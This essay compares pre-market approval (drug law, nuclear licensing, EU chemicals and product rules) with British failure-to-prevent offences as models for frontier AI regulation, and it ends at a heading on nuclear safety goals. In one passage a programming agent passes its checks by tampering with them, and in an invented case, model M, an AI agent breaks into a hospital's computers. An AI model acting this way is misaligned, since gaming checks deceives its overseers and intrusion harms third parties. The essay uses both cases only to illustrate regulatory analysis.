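# Proof of safety before release as an alternative to a procedures defence after harm: lessons for AI from drugs, nuclear power, medical devices and chemicals

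## Two legal designs: proof before release, or a defence after harm

Lawmakers can make a company answer for the safety of its products before the first sale or after something has gone wrong. A pre-market regime forbids the sale or use of a product until the maker has supplied evidence of safety. Medicines, nuclear reactors, medical devices and chemicals all fall under such laws in the United States, Europe or both. A failure-to-prevent offence applies after the event. An organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits a listed crime, such as bribery or fraud, and it cannot prove that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to stop such conduct. Lawyers call this proof the procedures defence. Britain has had offences of this kind since 2010.

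Both designs now figure in the debate about artificial intelligence, especially about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. No developer can guarantee that such a model is safe. Regulators approve drugs without such a guarantee, so its absence does not by itself rule out a pre-market regime for AI. The important questions are what a company must prove, to whom, and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

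### The two timelines

Medicines are the plainest example of proof before release. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* (2011), the section of American federal law on drug approval, forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. The company must therefore test the drug first and send the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe. It can begin sales only if the FDA approves the drug.

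The company bears the burden of proof throughout, which means it must show that the drug is safe and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The FDA does not have to show that the drug is dangerous. Under *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application), a rule in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, the agency may refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if the results fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell. A harmless drug can therefore stay off the market because nobody has yet done the work to show that it is harmless. However, the FDA can waive requirements, and it applies the safety criteria differently to drugs for life-threatening illnesses.

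The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes the same mechanism in general terms. Countries that require prior approval, the Commission wrote, treat products "as dangerous unless and until businesses do the scientific work" to demonstrate safety. Without such a requirement, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission rejected making the reversed burden of proof a general rule for products outside approval schemes.

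Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, and section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which covers fraud and applies to large organisations, use the other design, a defence after harm. Under these sections, a company needs nobody's permission to carry on business. A court examines its safeguards against bribery or fraud only if someone working for it commits the crime and a prosecutor brings a case. The prosecutor must first prove the underlying crime. For fraud, the Home Office (2024), Britain's interior ministry, explains in guidance on the 2023 Act that where nobody has prosecuted the individual, the prosecutor must prove that person's fraud to the criminal standard. The company must then show that at the time of the fraud it had such procedures as it was reasonable to expect, or that it was unreasonable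 to expect any. The standard for this defence is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely true than not.

The company therefore goes free if there is reasonable doubt about the fraud, however poor its safeguards were. Once the fraud is proven, the court convicts and fines the company even if the evidence on its safeguards is evenly balanced. *The Future of Corporate Liability*, a commentary from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, recommends the model because prosecutors need not prove corporate intent or direct involvement. It also suggests that the model typically removes the need to establish the principal offence, which is too strong for the British versions. The official notes to the *Bribery Act 2010* explain that the prosecutor must show that the briber would be guilty, though he or she need not have been convicted.

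In a drug application the company has to prove something about the product, whereas in a failure-to-prevent trial it has to prove something about its own diligence, and it can win even though the harm was grave. It cannot establish in advance that its procedures were reasonable, because only a court can decide that. The Home Office warns that its guidance is not a safe harbour, so a company that follows it exactly may still lose if it left particular risks in its business unaddressed. A drug company gets its answer before it sells anything, but the resulting delay burdens both the company and patients who might have benefited. Under the after-harm design customers get the product at once, but anyone who is injured has already borne the loss by the time a court examines the precautions.

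A country can use both designs. The Home Office guidance assumes that many companies covered by the fraud offence already answer to financial, environmental or health and safety regulators.

### Four things a company may have to supply before sale

"Proof before release" can mean much more or less than the FDA requires. A pre-market regime may require data, a self-declaration, an outside check or a regulator's permission, and these four differ most in what happens when the evidence is weak.

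The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the EU chemicals law known as REACH, centres on a demand for data, and its Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must, with some exceptions, register it with the European Chemicals Agency and file information on its properties, with more required at higher tonnages. In the text as it stood in January 2020, the agency ordinarily has three weeks to check that the file is complete, and manufacture may start if it raises no objection in that time. The text expressly excludes from this check any judgement of whether the data are good enough. The check can therefore stop a registration that lacks a required study but not one whose studies are poor, though the agency and national authorities have other powers to use later.

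With a self-declaration, the maker judges its own evidence. *Annex II Module A* of one European product directive sets out such a procedure, called internal production control. The manufacturer "declares on his sole responsibility" that the apparatus meets the directive's requirements, and nobody else has to agree before it goes on sale.

In an outside check, someone other than the maker assesses a product before it goes on the market. According to European Commission guidance, legislators may in many cases consider an external body necessary, and that body must be independent of the product it assesses, with no interest in it even as a user. Self-declarations and outside checks are both forms of conformity assessment, which the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) defines as the process of demonstrating whether a product, service, system, person or body fulfils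 specified requirements. A product can meet every specified requirement and still be dangerous in a way that none of them covers. The list of requirements may be nearly complete for a mature technology with a long accident record, but it may not be for a new one.

American drug law requires a regulator's permission before a drug can be sold. A regime counts as approval regulation when a regulator uses required tests to decide whether to allow or refuse a product. Inconclusive evidence most clearly prevents a sale under this arrangement, because an official with the power to refuse has read the evidence and judged it insufficient. A chemical company with an equally inconclusive but complete file could have started production after three weeks. A proposal that AI companies should prove safety before release therefore leaves out the main point unless it specifies which of these requirements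 it means.

### Residual risk

Even the strictest of these demands does not require a guarantee of safety. Engineers and regulators use the term residual risk for the risk that remains after all the chosen precautions have been taken. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on autonomous robots, explains this with the example of a playground. The builder can lower the climbing frame, soften the ground and remove sharp edges, but some children will still fall. Calling the playground safe means judging that the remaining falls are rare and mild enough to accept.

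No amount of testing could support a guarantee that a product will never cause harm. People can judge a risk acceptable while knowing that the harm might happen, and for that they need only a reasonable idea of how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whom it would affect. The European Commission drew a similar distinction in 2000. It held that precautionary measures must not aim at zero risk, which rarely exists, and that deciding what level of risk is acceptable is "an eminently political responsibility". It also held that under a prior approval scheme the legislator may not authorise a substance, except for tests, while the risk to human health "cannot be evaluated with sufficient certainty". On that view, a substance with a known and modest risk can be authorised, but not one whose risk is unmeasured, even if that risk would turn out to be smaller.

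This leaves open how much residual risk is too much. Van Lier and colleagues note that the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tells organisations to compare residual risk with an explicit tolerance, and that Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that residual risk is judged acceptable. Neither text sets the threshold. The preprint proposes that people may accept a residual risk when its possible harm has credible limits, when someone can publicly justify imposing it on those who bear it, and when the assessment can change as new facts come in. Likelihood alone does not decide the matter, because a catastrophe can be unacceptable even at a very low probability, and a frequent fault may be tolerable if its effects stay small and are easy to repair. These considerations are sensible, but two honest regulators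 could apply them and reach different verdicts on the same machine.

### Why alignment gives no guarantee

Developers of AI systems rely on alignment, the methods meant to make a system act as its developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because training shapes behaviour without specifying it. The engineers of a driverless underground train write rules that fix what the train will do. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer instead chooses a signal that scores the system's attempts, and the system finds by trial and error whatever way of acting scores best. In their preprint, van Lier and colleagues describe this signal as a proxy for the task. For example, a programming agent that scores whenever its code passes a set of checks can succeed by writing good code or by tampering with the checks, and the developer cannot tell from the score alone which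 habit the training has strengthened. Van Lier and colleagues also argue that full alignment is impossible in both theory and practice. Much of their argument concerns people, who disagree about values and change their minds. That part has little bearing on conduct that almost everybody would condemn, but the technical problem with training applies to such conduct too.

Testing cannot fully close the gap because it only samples the situations a system could meet. Van Lier and colleagues observe that designers gather limited experience of a system before it goes into use, and that when they simulate possible futures they do not know how probable each one is. If a system does something disastrous once in a billion sessions, a developer who runs a million test sessions has about one chance in a thousand of seeing it, even if the tests resemble real use perfectly. The same tests would almost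 certainly reveal a failure that occurs once in ten thousand sessions. A clean result is therefore evidence that a failure is not common, but it cannot show that the failure never happens, and it is weaker evidence about situations the testers did not think of.

### The case of model M

An invented case helps to compare the regimes. Model M is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software on its own. Its customers run one billion sessions with it a year. Once, without being instructed to, M breaks into a hospital's computers and causes a loss of £200 million. Spread over a year's sessions, the loss is 20 pence a session.

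Under a pre-market regime, a regulator has to judge the risk before the first of those sessions, when the break-in is at most a possibility that someone has written down. The first question is whether the company could have supplied good enough evidence for that judgement, given that its tests would very probably have shown nothing. The second is whether, if the regulator had known the figures in advance, one such event in a billion sessions would have been an acceptable residual risk given the value of M's work in all the others.

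Under a failure-to-prevent offence, a court would judge the company's procedures only after the hospital had suffered its loss. Lawmakers would first have to extend this design to computer break-ins, which are not among the crimes listed for the British fraud offence. The company would then have to prove that its procedures at the time of the break-in were as good as could reasonably be expected. Its lawyers would cite the 999,999,999 sessions without a break-in, while the prosecutor would cite the hospital's loss. The court would have to decide what procedures are reasonable for a machine whose makers knew they could not guarantee its behaviour.

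## Drug approval since 1938

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Doctors had safely used it as tablets and powder for some time. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, and its laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity, as Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), a history in the FDA's magazine. Diethylene glycol is a deadly poison, and medical journals had already published reports that it could damage the kidneys.

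The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, put more than 300 people in hospital and killed 105, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. Selling it was legal because federal law did not require safety tests or prohibit poisonous medicines. The FDA could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it. Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, which recovered all of the 240 gallons except the roughly six that caused the deaths.

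Accounts of the prosecution differ. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* describes misbranding as the only charge and gives the fine as $26,000, about $250 for each death. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* reports that the company pleaded guilty to 174 counts of adulterating and misbranding the product. Neither account includes a charge of selling an untested drug, since no such offence existed. The firm's owner denied responsibility, saying that the product had been made without error and that he could not have foreseen the result. This was a claim about his own diligence, the kind a procedures defence invites, and checking the medical journals would have undermined it.

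The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required the maker of a new drug to file an application with evidence of its safety before selling it. The application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, although the FDA could extend the period to 180 days. A drug could therefore go on sale even if nobody at the FDA had read the evidence or found it persuasive. The Act covered only safety, so a company could still sell a drug that was safe but ineffective.

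### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company introduced in 1957, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it in early pregnancy. In 1960, an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, thought the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. The application was still pending when news of the birth defects arrived from Europe.

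Ballentine credits the 1938 Act with saving the United States from the disaster. The Act did prevent general sale, but only because one official kept interrupting a process that would otherwise have ended in permission. The company had already given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental product, which the Act allowed without the FDA's agreement, and some American babies were born with the defects.

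Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962. From then on, a new drug needed the FDA's explicit approval, not just the absence of an objection, and companies had to submit their plans to the agency before testing a drug on people. They also had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug would have the effect they claimed. When the FDA applied this requirement to the drugs that had entered the market since 1938, it judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

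A regulator needs evidence of a drug's benefits to decide whether its risks are worth taking. The demand for proof of benefit was therefore a reasonable response to thalidomide, even though that drug worked well enough as a sedative.

### How an application proceeds

A company begins with laboratory and animal studies. It then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first human trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. At this stage, when few people are at risk, the FDA can still consent by not objecting, as it could under the 1938 act. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and participants must normally give informed consent.

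Federal regulations describe three phases of human testing. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and examines how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients with the disease and gives the first indication of whether the drug works. If the results justify continuing, phase 3 tests the drug on several hundred to several thousand patients. The trials meant to provide the main evidence for approval are called pivotal trials.

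A pivotal trial has to separate the drug's effect from everything else that might make patients better. The usual method is to assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, often a placebo, and to keep both patients and doctors from knowing who received which. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that poor execution can disqualify even a trial of this design. For example, if many participants drop out, those who remain may differ from those who left, in which case the comparison no longer isolates the drug's effect.

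The company then submits its application, which includes full reports of the studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA aims to decide within about ten months of accepting an application for a novel drug, or six if the drug promises a major improvement. It may refuse approval on the safety grounds, or because the manufacturing controls are inadequate, substantial evidence of effectiveness is missing, or the label is false or misleading.

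Approval covers the uses and doses on the label. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes, so patients can take it under conditions that the FDA never assessed. The agency can require a prominent boxed warning. Since 2007 it has also been able to restrict distribution and order further studies after approval. If new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, the FDA can withdraw approval after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. The health secretary can suspend approval at once if there is an imminent hazard.

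### What "safe" means

All drugs have adverse effects, so the FDA states in its 2026 draft that a drug is safe if its expected benefits outweigh its known and suspected harms under the conditions on the label. A drug with greater risks may need a larger benefit and stronger proof of that benefit.

The same side effect can therefore be acceptable in one drug and disqualifying in another. A drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 500 might be welcome to people with a cancer that would otherwise kill most of them within a year, but nobody would approve it for hay fever. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under a programme that restricted who could prescribe it and required pregnancy tests for women who could conceive. The drug was as dangerous to a foetus as it had been in 1960, but the agency now had evidence of a substantial benefit and a way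 to keep the drug away from pregnant women.

Weighing benefit against risk allows the regime to permit drugs whose safety nobody can guarantee. This works best when the people who bear the risk also receive the benefit, as most patients do. The judgement is harder when the harm falls on others, for instance when heavy use of an antibiotic breeds resistant bacteria that infect people who never took it.

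### The rule of three

How much risk can remain after trials in which nothing went wrong? Statisticians have a simple answer, which they call the rule of three.

Suppose a drug causes a serious event in a fraction *p* of patients, and *n* patients take it in trials. Each patient has a 1 − *p* chance of avoiding the event, so if their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If no events occur, the upper 95% bound on the risk is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, because any higher risk would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

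To find it, set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and take natural logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has the event, the largest risk that the result does not exclude at the 95% level is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. At that rate, a million people taking the drug would produce 2,000 cases, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 patients without an event. For a failure as rare as model M's break-in, the same method would require three billion clean sessions.

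The rule is also optimistic because it assumes that trial patients resemble later users, who may be older, sicker or on other medicines, and that doctors recognise the event when it happens. It does not cover harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts, or common conditions, such as heart attacks, that also occur without the drug.

The patient numbers that regulators expect reflect this arithmetic. *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), published by the FDA, is an international guideline for drugs used long term to treat conditions that do not threaten life. It is known as ICH E1, after the body that harmonises drug rules among the United States, Europe, Japan and other countries. ICH expects about 1,500 people in all to have taken such a drug before approval, many of them only briefly. For delayed effects that occur in 0.5% to 5% of patients,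 it considers 300 to 600 patients usually adequate, and it expects 100 patients to have taken the drug for at least a year. By the rule of three, if no patient has the effect, the upper bound on its rate is 0.5% with 600 patients and 3% with 100. A drug can meet these expectations and still have an undetected effect that seriously harms 1 in 100 patients after a year of use.

ICH E1 calls for more patients in some cases, such as when animal studies raise a concern or when the drug's benefit is small. The lower figures are a compromise, because a company that had to rule out every risk above 1 in 100,000 would need 300,000 patients, and for many diseases it could never recruit that many.

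### What approval misses

Trials of this size cannot reveal rare effects, so some problems emerge only after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, followed 222 new drugs and biological products for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals on safety grounds, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, and found 123 such events affecting 71 products, or 32%. Half of the affected products had been on the market for more than 4.2 years before their first event.

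That is a high proportion, but only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. In most of the other cases, the FDA learned something new about a drug and told doctors, who went on prescribing it with more care. The count also excludes harms that nobody has traced to a drug. Events were about twice as frequent among products with accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early indicator such as tumour shrinkage instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer or feel better.

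The rule of three does not cover harms like those caused by the painkiller Vioxx. The FDA approved the drug in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial with about 1,300 patients in each group. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 patients on Vioxx had suffered heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on placebo. Heart attacks are common enough that a doctor who saw one in a patient on Vioxx had no particular reason to blame the drug. The difference became clear only through comparison with the placebo group, and by then millions of people had taken Vioxx.

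Follow-up studies are supposed to fill the gaps in evidence that remain at approval. Moore and Furberg (2014) examined the 20 therapeutic drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had tested the effectiveness of drugs given expedited review in a median of 104 patients, compared with 580 for drugs given standard review. The FDA had asked for 85 further studies of the 20 drugs, and by 2013 the companies had completed or submitted only about two in five. Some of the rest may have been slow for good reasons, since patients have little motive to join a trial of a drug they can already get from a doctor. But the company's incentives also change at approval. Before approval, missing evidence keeps the drug off the market and costs the company money every month. Afterwards, the company can keep selling the drug with a study unfinished unless the regulator acts.

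### The drug lag

Other critics think that the system demands too much evidence. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 amendments had sharply reduced innovation. American companies introduced more than 40 new chemical entities a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they gained from the removal of useless ones, and he compared the net loss to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. In the same year the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many drugs had reached British patients first. This delay became known as the drug lag.

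A plausible mechanism supports the criticism. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, newspapers can name the victims and Congress can summon the officials responsible. If it delays a good drug, people die of a disease they already had, and usually nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for more evidence than patients would want.

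Peltzman's critics replied that the decline in new drugs began before 1962, and that counting new chemicals gives a minor variant of an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Other countries also introduced fewer drugs in the 1960s. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas addressed this point in 1978 by comparing the output of American and British research. Productivity had fallen in both countries but more steeply in the United States, which suggests that regulation explains some but not all of the decline.

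The part of the lag caused by slow review could be fixed. From 1992 companies paid fees that financed more reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that, for drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the FDA's median total review time was 322 days, against 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access under the fee system saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. These figures depend on how the economists converted sales into health, but the gap between them is wide. Speed still had a drawback, since Downing and colleagues (2017) found that products approved close to a review deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety events.

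Faster review does little to shorten trials. Among the drugs Moore and Furberg studied, median clinical development time was 7.5 years for standard drugs and 5.1 years for expedited ones, while review takes months. Anyone who wants to shorten the delay substantially has to accept less evidence before approval, or different evidence.

### From two pivotal trials to one

The FDA has been accepting fewer studies as proof that a drug works. Its officials generally took the 1962 requirement of substantial evidence to mean two adequate and well-controlled studies. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one such study could suffice together with confirmatory evidence, which might come from trials in a related disease or from drugs that work in the same way. Approvals based on a single trial then became common. BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020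 came to market with one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 they were most often based on one study.

In November 2025 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to very few patients. Critics found the proposal short of detail, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced a broader change, making a single pivotal trial the norm, in a medical journal article titled *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026). Former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque reported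 in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026).

Both men have since left the FDA, and the legal position is less clear than their announcement. In June 2026 the agency issued revised draft guidance on substantial evidence, which would let a company rely on either one trial with strong confirmatory evidence or one "highly persuasive" trial with weaker support from early-phase studies. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats reliance on one trial as a new default. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) concludes that the draft makes the single trial routine without explicitly making it the default. The second reading fits the text better, because reviewers may still recommend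 another trial and the statute has not changed. The document was still a draft in late August, and comments closed on 22 September.

Requiring one trial instead of two raises the risk of approving a useless drug, and by how much depends on how plausible the drug was to begin with. Under the usual threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial by luck, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a single trial detects nine in ten of those, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones would pass, so roughly a fifth of the successes would be false. If 500 of the candidates worked, fewer than 3% of the successes would be false. In its draft, the FDA warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when the drug's chances were low beforehand. It also allows for a looser threshold in some circumstances,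 such as a fatal disease without a good treatment.

A stricter threshold can make one trial as unlikely as two to produce a false positive by chance, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the trial's design, which would distort the result however many patients took part. Two trials with different designs are less likely to share a flaw, as the FDA acknowledges in the draft.

Fewer trials can also weaken the evidence on safety. Suppose a company drops its second trial and tests 1,500 people instead of 3,000. If none of them has a particular side effect, the largest risk compatible with that result is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000. The FDA accepts that a trial big enough to show that a drug works may still be too small or too short to show that it is safe, and that the company may then need a larger trial or another one. How often reviewers require this will matter more for patients' safety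 than the number of pivotal trials.

### Criminal liability alongside approval

American drug law combines approval with criminal liability. The 1938 Act makes it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded drugs, or new drugs without the required approval. The basic offence is one of strict liability, meaning the prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused knew about the violation.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) the Supreme Court applied the rule to individuals. Joseph Dotterweich managed a company that repackaged drugs bought from manufacturers, and some of its shipments were adulterated or misbranded. There was no evidence that he knew. The Court upheld his conviction five to four, reasoning that Congress had placed the burden on people in a responsible relation to a public danger, because customers could not protect themselves.

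*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned food, which falls under the same Act. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and FDA inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because his position had given him the authority to prevent or correct the problem. If a defendant presents evidence that he was powerless to do so, he must be acquitted unless the prosecutor proves beyond reasonable doubt that he was not.

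This liability is harsher than a British failure-to-prevent offence because a sensible system of delegation did not protect Park from conviction, but it is milder in that the burden of proof never passes to the accused. Penalties under the American rule have often been light; Park, for example, was fined $250.

Approval gives no immunity from these offences. The FDA approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to misbranding it by marketing it as less addictive than other opioids, and three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser offence that did not require proof that they had known of the false claims. However, the offences are adulteration, false claims and selling without approval, so a company that makes an approved drug properly and describes it honestly commits none of them, even if the drug turns out to kill people. Whether approval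 also blocks lawsuits by the victims' families is a separate question.

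## Nuclear licensing since 1954

A nuclear regulator has to judge the risk of a meltdown mainly by engineering analysis, because a reactor's designer cannot test thousands of reactors the way a drug company can test a drug on thousands of patients before the FDA decides whether to approve it. Unlike most patients, a reactor's neighbours may also bear the risk without receiving any of the benefit.

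### Adequate protection and reasonable assurance

The US government had a monopoly on nuclear power until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors, provided they had a licence. The Atomic Energy Commission issued these licences until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

Before it licenses a reactor to operate, the commission must find that operation will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Its regulations require "reasonable assurance" that the reactor will not endanger anyone. Adequate protection is the level of safety the reactor must meet, and reasonable assurance is how sure the commission must be that it does. The law sets no number for either. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that reasonable assurance does not mean proof beyond reasonable doubt. The applicant still bears the burden of proof,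 as a drug company does.

### Building before the safety questions are settled

The 1954 Act set up licensing in two stages. A company had to obtain a construction permit before building a plant, then apply for permission to run it once it was built.

The question reached the Supreme Court in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The company wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, a new type that makes more fuel than it uses, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The commission's advisory committee on reactor safety was at best noncommittal, but the commission granted a provisional construction permit in 1956. Three trade unions objected. After long hearings, the commission found reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could operate without undue risk. It also admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without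 a credible possibility of releasing significant quantities of radioactive material. It expected further research to settle this before the plant opened.

The Court upheld the permit. It reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve some problems during construction, so the commission could make a tentative finding first and a definitive one later. The company was building at its own risk, and the commission could not consider the money already spent when it decided on the operating licence. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each.

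Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Black, doubted that officials could ignore a finished plant. He wrote that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side, and that "[n]o agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

Later events gave some support to both opinions. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant in the Detroit reactor, and part of the fuel melted. The operators were still raising the power and had reached only a fraction of the design level, and no significant radioactivity escaped. The commission has very rarely refused an operating licence to a finished plant, which supports Douglas's point. A licensing board refused one in January 1984 because it lacked confidence in some contractors' work at the Byron plant in Illinois, but an appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the plant received its licence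 before the end of the year.

Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined licence, which settles the main safety questions before construction. Inspectors then check that the builder has met criteria fixed in advance. The combined licence largely answers Douglas's objection, but it suits a mature design better than an experimental one because it leaves less room to learn from building the first example.

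### Whether cost counts

The NRC sometimes orders the owner of an existing plant to add safety equipment, a practice known as backfitting. In 1985 it adopted a rule that generally allowed it to order a backfit only if the change would make the plant substantially safer and the improvement justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, argued that the Act forbade the NRC to consider cost at all.

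In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument but still struck down the rule because it let cost influence the definition of adequate protection. According to the court, the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without considering cost, and must then impose those measures on every plant, even if the owner says it cannot afford them. Adequate protection almost certainly allows some risk. The NRC may also require improvements beyond that level, and may weigh their cost as strictly as it likes. The agency rewrote the rule along these lines in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

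Nuclear law differs from drug law in how it treats residual risk. The FDA accepts more dangerous drugs for deadlier diseases. In a 1973 decision, the nuclear commission refused to accept more risk from a plant because people needed its power, since that need does not make the plant safer. The D.C. Circuit endorsed the decision. The stricter rule is easier to justify when many of the people at risk have not chosen to accept that risk.

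The adequate protection standard is less strict in practice than it sounds. The NRC has wide discretion over what counts as adequate, and a commissioner who thinks a precaution is too expensive can conclude that adequate protection does not require it. An outsider would struggle to tell whether cost had influenced that conclusion.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

In the early decades, regulators relied mainly on fixed design rules. Engineers listed serious accidents, such as the rupture of a large coolant pipe, and showed that the plant would withstand each one even if any single safety component also failed. They put several barriers between the fuel and the public in case one gave way. This method does not show how likely an accident is, and it can miss a combination of small failures that nobody listed.

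Probabilistic risk assessment is meant to fill both gaps. The first full assessment was the *Reactor Safety Study*, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed for the commission and completed in 1975. Analysts start with an event that could cause an accident and draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. For each system, they draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to possible causes.

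Suppose, for example, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years and has two backup diesel generators. A generator may fail to start because of its fuel supply (0.5% of the time), its cooling (0.5%) or its starter motor (0.4%), or because it is under repair (0.6%). Any of these is enough, so the fault tree adds them, and the generator fails about 2% of the time. If the two generators fail independently, both will fail 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time. Suppose also that the crew fails to restore power before the batteries run out in one case in five. The frequency of this accident is then

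0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.2 = 0.000004 a year, or once in 250,000 years.

The analysts repeat this for every sequence that ends in severe damage to the fuel and add up the results to get the core damage frequency. In further stages, they estimate how much radioactivity would escape and how many people it would harm.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the generators fail independently. If a shared cause such as a flood disables both generators one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and the accident becomes three and a half times as frequent. In 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the cables of many safety systems at once. At Fukushima in 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power, then a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators.

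Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later a stuck valve and operator errors caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, so the study was a better guide to what might go wrong than the dispute over its meltdown estimate suggested.

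### The 1986 safety goals and the accident record

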